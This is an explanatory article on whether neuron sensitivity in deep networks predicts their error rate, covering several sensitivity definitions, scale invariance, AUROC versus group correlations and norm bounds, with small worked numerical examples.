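# Does neuron sensitivity predict the error rate of deep networks?

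## Neurons, perturbations and the three things sensitivity might predict

Neuron sensitivity is how much the units in an artificial neural network change their output when someone slightly disturbs the network, most often by altering its input. A network's error rate is the share of inputs that it misclassifies. Sensitivity can be measured without the correct answers needed to calculate an error rate, using only a second run of the network. Since 2018, several research groups have reported that the two are correlated, and some have used sensitivity to guess which of a model's answers are wrong before anyone checks them.

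### Why anyone wants to predict errors without labels

The usual way to find a model's error rate is to run it on test inputs that people have already labelled with the correct answers. *Neuron Sensitivity-Guided Test Case Selection*, a 2024 software-testing paper by Huang, Bu and colleagues, is motivated by the cost of this labelling. Developers can often collect many images cheaply, but someone then has to label them, and medical images need a specialist. According to *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026), the number of fresh labelled examples sufficient to estimate a model's error to within α grows as 1/α², so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many labels.

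A deployed model also receives inputs that nobody will ever label. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) deals with a detector that processes live radar echoes. Its operators generally cannot observe an echo's true label, so they have to estimate the error rate from the trained detector, the data from the training stage and the unlabelled echoes. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) addresses a similar task, estimating a newly built model's performance on an unlabelled dataset by comparing its behaviour there with its behaviour on its own training data.

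*Toward a theory of Evaluability* also shows that an evaluator still needs a minimum number of labelled examples, no matter how many unlabelled ones are available, and that this minimum rises with the richness of the family of classifiers under consideration. Using a label-free predictor such as sensitivity therefore requires assuming that a link between score and error observed on labelled data also holds on unlabelled data.

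### A small classifier

LibreTexts' *A simple network to classify handwritten digits* describes a network small enough to serve as an example throughout. Its input is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, represented as 784 numbers between 0 (white) and 1 (black). These feed a hidden layer of 15 neurons, which feeds an output layer of 10 neurons, one for each digit. The network predicts the digit whose output neuron has the highest value.

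A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant (its bias), and passes the sum *z* through a fixed function. *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, from Neural Networks and Deep Learning, uses the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any sum to a number between 0 and 1. The output is the neuron's activation for a given image. The small digit network has 11,910 weights and 25 biases, and training adjusts them until its predictions on a set of labelled images are mostly right. A deep network has the same structure with more hidden layers.

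Larger classifiers typically end in a softmax layer. The last ordinary layer gives each class a raw score, its logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose an image of a 7 produces a logit of 4 for "7", 3 for "9", 1 for "1" and 0 for the other seven digits. Softmax then gives "7" a probability of about 65%, which is the softmax confidence, and "9" about 24%. The gap of 1 between the top two logits is the margin. Because softmax is exponential, small changes in the logits can change the confidence a lot. Raising the logit for "7" from 4 to 5 increases the confidence from 65% to 83%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, warned that softmax confidence can be misleading. When they fed random noise to a digit classifier, it assigned a probability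 of 91% to its predicted digit.

Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and records the result at every position, producing a map of numbers (a feature map, or channel) for each filter. In *HarDNN*, Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020) call each number in the map a neuron, whereas Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, treat the entire channel as one neuron. A sensitivity figure for "a neuron" may therefore describe one number or several thousand.

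Measuring individual neurons is also partly a convention. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most strongly excite a single neuron with those that most strongly excite a random mixture of neurons. The images within each set shared recognisable features to much the same extent. They concluded that the information is probably in the layer as a whole more than in its individual units.

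### What it means to perturb a network

A perturbation is a small change, and there are three places to make one. One is the input. A tester can turn the image of the 7 a few degrees or blur it slightly, run the network again and compare the 15 hidden activations with those from the original image. The size of the change in a neuron's activation is its response sensitivity. Ordinary changes like these, which don't alter the correct label, are benign transformations. An attacker can instead search for a tiny change that makes the network misclassify the image, and the altered image is an adversarial example.

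The tester can also perturb an activation instead of the image. For example, the tester can pause the computation after the hidden layer, change one neuron's activation from 0.2 to 0.9, and then run the output layer. The natural measurement here is the neuron's tolerance, the smallest change to its activation that changes the predicted class. A neuron with low tolerance is highly sensitive.

Perturbing a weight differs from both in that the change stays in place for every image the network subsequently processes. Training depends on the effects being gradual. Neural Networks and Deep Learning contrasts sigmoid neurons, where a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output, with the older perceptron, whose output is either 0 or 1 and can flip. The predicted digit can also change abruptly, even when the neurons are smooth. Activations and logits can shift considerably without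 changing the prediction, until the second-highest logit overtakes the highest. Response sensitivity and tolerance can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same neuron.

Sensitivity analysis, the general study of how variation in a model's inputs affects its output, is much older than deep learning. In the late 1980s Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, applied the idea to single units, defining a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. They wanted to remove useless units and explained why the size of the weights was not enough to identify them. For example, the effects of several large weights may cancel, or the neurons downstream may already be so close to their maximum that extra input hardly changes their output. Researchers are still studying whether weight indicates importance. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones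 in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) sorts neurons into ten bands by weight, perturbs the weights one band at a time and measures the change in accuracy.

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples and gave researchers a reason to study small perturbations that had little to do with pruning. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues compared each neuron's output on a clean image with its output on the adversarial version. Huang and colleagues later replaced the adversarial version with a benignly transformed one and used the comparison to look for ordinary mistakes.

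### Inputs, neurons and models

"Sensitivity predicts error" can mean three different things.

Sensitivity might predict which inputs a given model will misclassify. Huang and colleagues apply a benign transformation to each unlabelled image, add up the changes in activation over a chosen set of neurons, and send the images with the highest totals to human labellers first. Their worked example has six inputs and three neurons. Transforming one input changes the activations from 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, so its neuron sensitivity score is 0.4. Transforming another leaves all three activations unchanged, so it scores 0. The remaining four score 0.3, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1. The method predicts that the model is most likely to misclassify the input that scores 0.4.

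Sensitivity might predict which neurons cause errors when something disturbs them. Mahmoud and colleagues study hardware faults, such as a bit flip in a self-driving car's computer. They corrupt one value in a feature map while the network processes an image, then check whether the network still classifies the image correctly. The share of these corruptions that cause a misclassification measures how vulnerable that feature map is. An engineer can then have the chip compute the most vulnerable maps twice and compare the results.

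Predicting the error rate can also mean that, among several models, the more sensitive ones have higher error rates. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained thousands of networks with different sizes and training procedures. For most comparisons, they kept only the networks that classified every training image correctly. They computed each network's average Jacobian norm, which measures the overall size of the derivatives of its class probabilities with respect to the input pixels, and compared it with the generalization gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. When training accuracy is 100%, this gap equals the test error rate.

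Evidence for one of these claims does not carry over to the others. For example, a measure that works for comparing inputs can fail for comparing models. Many networks replace the sigmoid with ReLU, a function that leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If we multiply the incoming weights and bias of every neuron in one hidden ReLU layer by ten and divide the outgoing weights by ten, every logit and prediction stays the same, but blurring an image now changes that layer's activations ten times as much. The sum of these changes ranks the images exactly as well as before, but it is useless for comparing the two networks. Novak and colleagues avoid this particular problem because they differentiate the final probabilities, which the rescaling does not change.

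Even a measure taken at the output can mislead when used to compare models. Szegedy and colleagues measured the average distortion needed to make each of six digit classifiers misclassify every training image. A linear classifier trained with an extreme penalty on large weights was the hardest to fool. It needed an average distortion of 0.14 but had the worst test error of the six, 20%. A network with two hidden layers needed only 0.058 and had a test error of 1.64%. The linear model was stable because the penalty had weakened its response to every change in the input, including the differences between digits.

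The reverse inference, from models to inputs, also fails, because average sensitivity over ten thousand test images can track the error rate even when sensitivity at a single image is a poor guide to whether the network misclassifies it. Novak and colleagues studied single images separately and found some misclassified images with far lower Jacobian norms than correctly classified ones.

The claim about neurons differs most from the other two. In a fault-injection experiment, the injected fault causes the error, often on an image that the undisturbed network classified correctly. Engineers can use the results to decide which part of the network to protect, but not to determine which photographs an undamaged network will get wrong. A critical neuron is also not defective. In Mozer and Smolensky's terms, a unit has high relevance if the network does worse without it, as one would expect of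 a useful unit.

### Correlation and AUROC

Two kinds of statistic carry most of the evidence. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points in a scatter plot follow a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear trend) to 1 (a perfect rising line). The Spearman correlation discards the values and keeps only their ranks. For *n* items without ties, where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks, it is

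$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n^3 - n}$$

Suppose four groups of images have sensitivity scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and error rates of 1%, 2%, 4% and 40%. The Spearman correlation is exactly 1, because sensitivity and error rate rank the groups in the same order. The Pearson correlation is about 0.81, because the last group's error rate is far above the trend of the other three. With only a few items, a high correlation is easy to get. If ten items are in perfect order except for one swapped pair of neighbours, the Spearman correlation is still 0.988.

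For single inputs, the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is more informative. The curve plots the share of errors that each threshold on the score catches against the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags. Under the interpretation given by Hendrycks and Gimpel, the AUROC for error prediction is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) also derives this interpretation from the integral. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the network misclassifies the inputs with scores of 0.4 and 0.25 among the earlier six (0.4, 0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.1 and 0), there are eight pairs of one error and one correct answer. The error has the higher score in seven of them, so the AUROC is 0.875.

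Accuracy would be a poor substitute for AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier misclassified 1.69% of its test images, so an error detector that never flagged anything would have been right more than 98% of the time. But AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so a tester with money for 500 labels also wants the fault detection rate, which is the share of the method's selected inputs that are misclassified.

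Correlation and AUROC can make the same relationship look very different in strength, particularly when the correlation is calculated across groups. For example, a tester might sort 10,000 images by sensitivity into ten groups of 1,000 and find an error rate of 1% in the least sensitive group, 2% in the next, and so on up to 10%. Across the ten groups, the correlation between sensitivity and accuracy is −1. Across the 10,000 individual images, the correlation between an image's group and whether the network got it right is about −0.13. If the order within each group carries no information, the AUROC is about 0.66. A tester who labels the whole most sensitive group finds 100 errors, compared with the 55 expected in a random thousand images, which is a much smaller improvement than a correlation of −1 suggests.

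Statisticians use the term "ecological fallacy" for the mistake of treating a correlation between group averages as a correlation between individuals. *Investigating the ecological fallacy through sampling distributions constructed from finite populations* states that the first cannot be used to estimate the second. *How group structure impacts the numbers at risk for coronary artery disease* gives an example from real medical data. The correlation between a genetic risk score and a conventional risk estimate was 0.009 across 263,087 people, but 0.39 across the averages of the 21 centres that had examined them. Huang and colleagues' correlations between sensitivity and accuracy are also across groups, with ten groups of images for each network.

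## How a neuron's sensitivity is measured

There are at least three ways to measure how sensitive a neuron is. Zhang and colleagues disturb the image and measure how much a neuron's activation changes. *One Neuron to Fool Them All* (Suri and Evans, 2020) disturbs the activation itself and measures how large the disturbance must be to change the prediction. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) disturbs the image, measures how much worse the network's output becomes, and attributes a share of that decline to each neuron.

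### Response sensitivity and the sensitivity ratio

Zhang and colleagues start from a trained network and *N* pairs of images, each a clean image *x* and a perturbed version *x′*. For a neuron *m* whose feature map *F* contains *d* numbers, response sensitivity is

$$\sigma(m)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert F^m(x_i)-F^m(x_i')\rVert_1$$

The double bars mean the sum of absolute values. We compare the two feature maps position by position, average the absolute differences, and then average over the image pairs. This gives one non-negative number per neuron, in the same units as the activation. Zhang and colleagues rank the neurons within each layer by this number and call the highest-ranked ones (typically the top 10%) sensitive neurons.

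Dividing by *d* stops large feature maps from scoring high just because they contain more numbers, but it also hides where the change happened. In a map of 1,024 numbers, a change of 5 at ten positions gives about the same score as a change of 0.05 everywhere. Because the maps are compared position by position, shifting the image can also raise the score when the neuron detects the same feature with the same strength. If a map contains a single 1 and the shift moves it to the next position, the absolute differences add up to 2.

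Activations differ in size from layer to layer, so Zhang and colleagues also define a sensitivity ratio, which divides each change by the clean activation:

$$\sigma_{\text{ratio}}(m)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert F^m(x_i)-F^m(x_i')\rVert_1}{\lVert F^m(x_i)\rVert_1}$$

A ratio of 0.1 means that the perturbation typically changes the neuron's output by a tenth of its size.

### Tolerance

Suri and Evans need only one image and no perturbed copy. If *D*(*x*) is the network's prediction and *D̃* its prediction after someone adds δ to neuron *m*'s activation, the tolerance is

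$$\Delta(m,x)=\min\{\,|\delta| : \tilde D^{m}_{\delta}(x)\neq D(x)\,\}$$

They call this number the neuron's sensitivity, even though a larger value means a less sensitive neuron. They also describe it as the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, but the formula compares the new prediction with the original one, not with the correct label. If the network has already misclassified the image, the smallest perturbation that changes its prediction may correct it.

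Tolerance depends on both the neuron and the image, so ranking neurons requires a summary across images, such as the average over the training set. For neurons that feed the logits directly, tolerance can be calculated in closed form from the margin and the outgoing weights. For neurons in earlier layers, finding it requires a search.

The definition allows changes that the neuron can't produce. A ReLU neuron can't output a negative number, and some neurons barely vary. Suri and Evans ordered 512 neurons by tolerance and found that the last hundred or so had almost no variance across the dataset. These neurons' tolerances describe changes that no real image is likely to cause. A neuron with no effect on the logits has infinite tolerance, which makes averaging tolerance over images useless.

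### Dividing the damage among neurons

DeepSensor, the method of Jin and colleagues, measures how the loss changes when an image is slightly perturbed, and uses the Shapley value to assign part of that change to each neuron. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, divides a group's result among its members. Each member's share is the average change in the result when that member joins the group, taken over all possible orders in which members could join one at a time, and the shares add up to the whole result.

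Here the members are neurons, and a neuron that has not joined has its activation set to zero. Let *v*(*s*) be the change in loss when only the neurons in the set *s* are working. The share of neuron *n*, out of all the neurons *N*, is

$$\psi(n)=\sum_{s\ni n}\frac{(|s|-1)!\,(|N|-|s|)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(s)-v(s\setminus\{n\})\bigr]$$

Jin and colleagues call a neuron "excitable" if its share exceeds 0.5.

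Unlike response sensitivity and tolerance, this calculation requires the correct label, because the loss depends on it. Using the predicted class instead would measure a loss of confidence, which is not necessarily a move towards error. The exact calculation is also impractical, because it sums over every possible set of working neurons. Even the small digit classifier LeNet-5, with 268 neurons by Jin and colleagues' count, has more than 10⁸⁰ such sets, so any usable version has to approximate the sum.

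The threshold of 0.5 is hard to reconcile with the formula. In one worked example, 37% of a network's 12,426 neurons are excitable. If each of these about 4,600 neurons had a share above 0.5, their shares would add up to at least 2,300. A loss of 2,300 would mean a probability of e^(−2300) for the correct class, so the other neurons would need negative shares that cancel almost all of that total. The experiments more likely used a rescaled version of the shares.

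### The definitions applied to two neurons

Consider a network that looks at a single pixel of brightness *x*, between 0 and 1, and classifies it as "bright" or "dark". It has two hidden ReLU neurons:

$$A=\text{ReLU}(4x),\qquad B=\text{ReLU}(x-0.3)$$

The logit for "bright" is 0.5*A* + 4*B*, and the logit for "dark" is always 1.4. At a brightness of 0.5, *A* is 2 and *B* is 0.2. The "bright" logit is therefore 1.8, and the network predicts "bright" with a margin of 0.4.

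If the pixel dims to 0.45, *A*'s response falls to 1.8 and *B*'s to 0.15, so their response sensitivities are 0.2 and 0.05. By this measure, *A* is four times as sensitive as *B*.

To measure tolerance, we return to the original pixel and change one activation at a time. Each unit of *A* adds 0.5 to the logit and each unit of *B* adds 4, so the margin reaches zero when *A* falls by 0.8 or *B* falls by 0.1. The prediction changes just beyond these values. By this measure, *B* is eight times as sensitive as *A*.

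The two definitions rank the neurons in opposite orders because response sensitivity depends on the connections from the input to the neuron, while tolerance depends on the connections from the neuron to the output. Dividing response sensitivity by tolerance takes both sets of connections into account. This gives 0.25 for *A* and 0.5 for *B*, which are the fractions of the margin that each neuron's change removed. Their sum, 0.75, matches the margin's total drop from 0.4 to 0.1 only because both changes push towards "dark" and both neurons feed the logits directly.

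If "bright" is correct, dimming the pixel raises the loss by 0.131 with both neurons working, by 0.061 with only *A* working, and by 0.134 with only *B* working. Each neuron's Shapley share is the average increase it contributes over the two orders in which the neurons can be added, which is 0.03 for *A* and 0.10 for *B*.

### The scale problem

The tenfold rescaling described earlier for a whole ReLU layer also works on a single neuron. If we apply it to *B* alone, *B* becomes ReLU(10*x* − 3), and the "bright" logit becomes 0.5*A* + 0.4*B*. Since ReLU(10*z*) is 10 × ReLU(*z*), no logit changes. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines this operation for any hidden neuron in a ReLU network and any positive factor. The sensitivity measures react to it as follows:

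| Measure | *A* | *B* | *B* after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response sensitivity | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Tolerance | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Sensitivity ratio | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shapley share | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Response sensitivity and tolerance both grow tenfold, which makes *B* look more sensitive by the first measure and less sensitive by the second. Both rankings reverse, so the two measures still disagree. The sensitivity ratio does not change because the change in activation and the clean activation grow by the same factor. The Shapley share does not change because it depends only on the network's output and on setting neurons to zero, and the tenfold scaling affects neither.

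Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, tested how much rescaling can disrupt a ranking of neurons by activation variance, a score for choosing which neurons to keep when shrinking a network. Variance measures how much a neuron's activation differs between images, not its response to a perturbation, but it also depends on the neuron's scale. Asiaee rescaled the 256 neurons in the last hidden layer of an image classifier by random factors between 0.01 and 100, without changing the network's outputs, and selected the half with the highest variance before and after. The overlap between the two selections (neurons in both, divided by neurons in either) was 0.35, compared with about 0.33 for two random halves.

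Random factors spanning four orders of magnitude are extreme, though, and training may leave neurons on much more similar scales. Without rescaling, Asiaee's scale-invariant alternative performed about the same as variance. Removing half the neurons in the last hidden layer of a 100-class image classifier left accuracy at 53.4% with the invariant score and 52.6% with variance. The rescaling argument proves that response sensitivity can't be a property of the function a network computes, but it doesn't show that rankings within an ordinary trained network are meaningless.

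### What normalising repairs

The sensitivity ratio removes the dependence on scale by dividing by the clean activation. Suri and Evans instead subtract the neuron's mean activation from its tolerance and divide by the standard deviation of its activation across images. This also cancels a rescaling, but subtracting the mean is odd because tolerance is a change in activation and the mean is a level. Dividing by the standard deviation alone would cancel the rescaling too, and would express tolerance relative to the neuron's usual variation. When they tried to use the normalised version as a training objective, it produced degenerate solutions, with inflated logits or extremely small weights, and they replaced it with a simpler one.

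The ratio still depends on the neuron's baseline. Neuron *A* is never negative, so we can raise its bias by 1 and lower the bias of the "bright" logit by 0.5 without changing any prediction. *A* then falls from 3 to 2.8 when the pixel dims. The change is still 0.2, but the ratio drops from 0.10 to 0.07. Dividing the change by the neuron's standard deviation avoids this problem, because adding a constant to the neuron's output doesn't alter its standard deviation.

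The ratio is also hard to use in practice because many ReLU neurons output zero or close to it on any given image. If an activation rises from 0.01 to 0.06, the change is the same size as *B*'s original 0.05, but the ratio is 5. If the clean activation is exactly zero, the ratio is undefined. Averaging the ratios over images can let a few near-zero activations dominate the result. For example, 99 images with a ratio of 0.1 and one with a ratio of 100 average about 1.1. Dividing the average change by the average activation is more stable and still cancels the scale.

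This instability probably explains a pattern in Zhang and colleagues' measurements. They attacked an image classifier at eight strengths and calculated the ratio before and after each ReLU. Before the twelfth ReLU, the ratio rose smoothly from 0.83 at the weakest attack to 1.54 at the strongest. After that ReLU, it jumped from 5.4 to 20.6 between the first two strengths and then varied between 17 and 21. They concluded that ReLU layers amplify the error, but a ReLU can't increase the distance between two numbers. It leaves the distance unchanged if both are positive and shrinks it otherwise. If the ReLU acts directly on the convolution's output, the absolute change in any channel can't increase, so a higher ratio for that channel must come from a smaller denominator.

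There are ways other than rescaling to change a network without changing its function, and *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes two. The first is to add a neuron with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. This neuron has no effect on any prediction, so its Shapley share is zero and its tolerance infinite, as they should be, but its response sensitivity or sensitivity ratio can be as high as we like. The second is to duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. Each copy has the original's response sensitivity, so a sum over neurons counts the same response twice, while the tolerance of each copy doubles if it feeds the logits directly. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) makes the general point that scale invariance is desirable in a measure used to compare networks, but doesn't guarantee invariance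 to other changes of this kind or make the measure sound.

### Measures built to be invariant

The simplest fix is to multiply a neuron's activity by the size of its outgoing weights, so that a disconnected neuron scores zero. Asiaee's invariant score is the activation variance times the sum of the squared outgoing weights. In the stress test, it selected the same neurons before and after rescaling. Applying the same idea to response sensitivity gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for *A* and 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 for *B*, the amounts by which each neuron lowered the "bright" logit.

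Work on larger models uses similar products. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) scores neurons by activation size times the length of the outgoing weight vector, on the grounds that activation alone shows how strongly a neuron responds but not how much it affects later layers. *NEAT* (2025), which looks for neurons associated with particular concepts in language models, uses activation size, outgoing weight length and their product as separate baselines. Of these, only the product stays the same when the neuron is rescaled.

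Even the product is fully reliable only in the last hidden layer. In earlier layers, a neuron's outgoing weights are also the incoming weights of the next layer's neurons. Rescaling one of those next-layer neurons changes the product for every neuron that feeds into it, although the network still computes the same function.

Another approach is to fix the scale before measuring. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) shows that one can rescale each hidden neuron until its incoming and outgoing weights have the same overall size. If we balance our two neurons this way, counting weights but not biases, we get response sensitivities of 0.07 for *A* and 0.10 for *B*, whichever version of *B* we start from.

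Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, took a more general route. An ordinary derivative measures how much the output changes per unit of perturbation, so it depends on the unit. If we record pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the Jacobian norm shrinks by a factor of 255. Their influence measure instead compares two effects of the same perturbation:

$$\text{FI}=\max_{h}\frac{(\nabla f\cdot h)^2}{h^{\top}G\,h},\qquad G=\sum_{k}p_k\,(\nabla\log p_k)(\nabla\log p_k)^{\top}$$

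Here *h* is the direction of the perturbation, *p_k* is the probability of class *k*, and *f* is the negative logarithm of the probability of either the predicted or the correct class. The numerator is the squared rate at which *f* changes along *h*, and the denominator is the squared rate at which the whole set of class probabilities changes. The maximum is over all directions that change the probabilities. A change of units affects the numerator and denominator equally, so it leaves the measure unchanged. Shu and Zhu prove that the measure is also invariant to any smooth, reversible change in how the perturbation is described.

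They applied it to pixels and weights. The definition works for activations too, but in our example it gives *A* and *B* the same value, 0.67. With only two classes, one probability must fall by as much as the other rises, so every neuron that affects them gets the same score.

The problem is wider than two classes. Whenever the perturbation is flexible enough to move the class probabilities in every possible direction, the formula reduces to

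$$\text{FI}=\frac{1}{p}-1$$

where *p* is the probability of the chosen class. An image with 784 pixels normally provides enough flexibility for ten classes. If the chosen class is the predicted one, *p* is the softmax confidence, and the measure ranks images exactly as low confidence would. On one of Shu and Zhu's networks, 5% of test images scored above 0.678, which corresponds to a confidence below 60%. If the chosen class is the correct one, the ranking is the same as ranking by loss. That applies to their experiment on detecting outliers, in which they planted images of two overlapping digits among ordinary ones. The influence measure and the Jacobian norm had nearly identical ROC curves, although the influence measure did better on precision, the share of flagged images that really were outliers.

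The measure can provide information that confidence does not when the perturbation is narrow, such as a change to one pixel or one neuron in a ten-class network. Even then it does not account for strength, so two neurons in the last hidden layer receive the same score if their outgoing weights have the same proportions but differ tenfold in size. Making the measure independent of the unit of perturbation also removes information about how far an activation moves. The product of response and outgoing weight retains that information.

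Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Breach in the Shield*, extended the influence measure to language models by treating the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word) as a classification. For multiple-choice questions, they restricted the classes to the answer letters. They averaged over many inputs to score weights, and over successive tokens to score longer answers. By the same algebra, if there are four answer letters and a perturbation has three independent effects on their probabilities, the measure depends only on confidence.

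*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) studies a "knowledge matrix" as a replacement for hidden activations. Each image's matrix has one row per class and one column per pixel, plus a column for the biases. Each pixel entry is the pixel's value times the derivative of the class's logit with respect to that pixel, and each row adds up to the class's logit. At almost every input to a ReLU network, the matrix depends only on the function that the network computes near that input, so none of the function-preserving changes described above can affect it. The difference between the matrices for a clean and a perturbed image is therefore an invariant measure of the whole network's response, but not of any individual neuron's.

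Invariance did not make the matrix better than the last hidden layer's activations at detecting adversarial examples. In Armenta's comparison, the activations gave better results with five of six detectors and on all 16 attacks. The detectors were applied to a single fixed network, in which each neuron has the same scale for every image.

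## Why sensitivity should track error, and when it need not

A change in a neuron's activation can cause a mistake only if it alters the logits enough to overcome the margin and change the predicted class. For sensitivity to predict error, some predictions must be easier to change than others, and the ones that change easily must tend to be wrong. The first condition follows from the arithmetic of logits and margins, but the second depends on the task and cannot be established by measuring the network alone.

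### From one neuron to the label

Each logit is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, plus a bias. Suppose the network predicts class *c*, the rival is class *r*, and we add δ to the activation of neuron *m*. Each logit changes by δ times the neuron's weight to that class, so the margin becomes

$$(z_c-z_r)-\delta\,(w_{m,r}-w_{m,c})$$

The prediction changes once this falls below zero. The tolerance is therefore the margin divided by the difference between the neuron's weights to the rival class and to the predicted class:

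$$\Delta(m,x)=\frac{z_c-z_r}{\lvert w_{m,r}-w_{m,c}\rvert}$$

Suri and Evans give the same formula without the absolute value, so that the sign shows whether the activation has to rise or fall.

With a margin of 2 and a weight difference of 0.5, the tolerance is 4. With a weight difference of 2, it is 1. If blurring the image moves the neuron by 1.5 in the rival's favour, the label changes only in the second case, even though the neuron's response is the same in both. Raising the margin to 4 would raise the tolerance in the second case to 2, and the same blur would no longer change the label. Predicting whether the label changes therefore requires the neuron's response, its outgoing weights and the margin.

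With more than two classes, the runner-up is not always the first to overtake the predicted class as the neuron's activation changes. Suppose the runner-up trails by 2 with a weight difference of 0.5, while a third class trails by 3 with a weight difference of 2. The activation has to change by 4 for the runner-up to win, but only by 1.5 for the third class to win. The tolerance is the smallest such change over all rival classes.

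A real disturbance also moves many neurons at once, and their effects on the margin can add up or cancel. For example, if 100 neurons each move by 0.1 and have a weight difference of 0.5, each one changes the margin by 0.05. If all these changes are toward the rival, the margin falls by 5. If their directions are random, the total change is typically about 0.5. With a margin of 2, the label changes in the first case and almost never in the second. The neuron sensitivity score of Huang and colleagues would be 10 in both cases, because it does not depend on the direction of the responses, the outgoing weights or the margin. The score can still predict label changes if images with large responses also tend to have small margins, but the arithmetic does not guarantee this.

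### Deeper layers and norm bounds

There is no such formula for neurons in earlier layers, because a change there passes through other neurons that may switch on or off. We can approximate one by treating the network as linear near the current input. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) measures distances with DeepFool, an attack that makes this approximation for changes to the image. DeepFool divides the gap between two class scores by the length of the difference between their gradients, which is the tolerance formula with gradients in place of weights. It then takes a step of that length and repeats the process until the prediction changes.

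Another approach is to look for a guarantee. The norm of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a disturbance. Since ReLU never increases distances, the whole network can't stretch a disturbance by more than the product of its layers' norms:

$$\lVert\delta_{\text{out}}\rVert\le\lVert W_L\rVert\cdots\lVert W_2\rVert\,\lVert W_1\rVert\,\lVert\delta_{\text{in}}\rVert$$

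*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves the general rule behind this: applying two functions in sequence stretches distances by at most the product of their maximum stretches.

The bound also applies to a disturbance that starts inside the network, but only the norms of the layers after it count. Suppose a network has three layers with norms of 2, 3 and 4. A change to the image can grow by a factor of at most 24, and a change to a neuron in the first hidden layer by at most 12. If the margin is 2, that neuron's tolerance is at least 2/(12√2), or about 0.12. The √2 allows for the worst case, in which the predicted class's logit falls by as much as the rival's rises.

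*An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues, 2023) uses such products to work out how coarsely a chip can round its numbers before a network becomes unreliable. It treats rounding as a small disturbance at every layer and adds up the corresponding products, which gives 24 + 12 + 4 = 40 for our three layers. The derivation wrongly bounds the change in a ReLU's output by the ReLU of the change in its input, which is zero whenever that change is negative. The final inequality still holds, because it needs only the fact that ReLU doesn't increase distances.

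These bounds are loose mainly because they assume that the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a norm of 10, so the bound is 100, but together they leave the inputs unchanged. The bounds also ignore much of what activation functions do. Syed and Hu (2025) point out in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* that they would hold just as well for functions that reverse the sign of a change, which ReLU and sigmoid never do. Some earlier work made the bound for sigmoid networks even looser by taking the sigmoid's maximum slope to be 1. Luo and colleagues show that it is 1/4, so using 1 makes the bound 64 times too large after three sigmoid layers.

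Calculating the exact maximum stretch is NP-hard, and Syed and Hu describe a trade-off between tight bounds that are too slow to compute for large networks and looser bounds that are fast. But a tighter bound would not solve the problem of predicting errors, because the maximum is taken over all possible inputs and is therefore one number for the whole network. Dividing each image's margin by that number does not change how the images rank.

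Maheshwari and colleagues also measured how much two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-19, amplify disturbances. For 16,500 images, they divided the relative change in the logits by the relative change in the image. With DeepFool's perturbations, the average was about 102 for AlexNet and 117 for VGG-19, and individual images ranged from 12 to 825. With random perturbations of the same size, the average was below 2 for AlexNet and about 3 for VGG-19. At an amplification of 100, changing an image by 0.1% changes the logits by 10%, while at 2 it changes them by only 0.2%. Because the direction of a disturbance matters this much, a blur, a rotation and an attack can give very different sensitivities for the same image. The experiment doesn't show how loose the bound is, because the researchers did not calculate the norm product for either network.

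### From a changed label to a wrong one

Sensitivity is measured without using the correct labels. Suppose a network misclassifies 5% of a set of cat and dog images. If the correct labels are swapped, so that cats count as dogs and dogs as cats, its error rate becomes 95%. The network and the images haven't changed, so every response sensitivity, tolerance and Jacobian norm stays the same. In any two-class task, this swap changes an error rate of *e* to 1 − *e*. If sensitivity identified errors with an AUROC of 0.8 before the swap, its AUROC is 0.2 afterwards.

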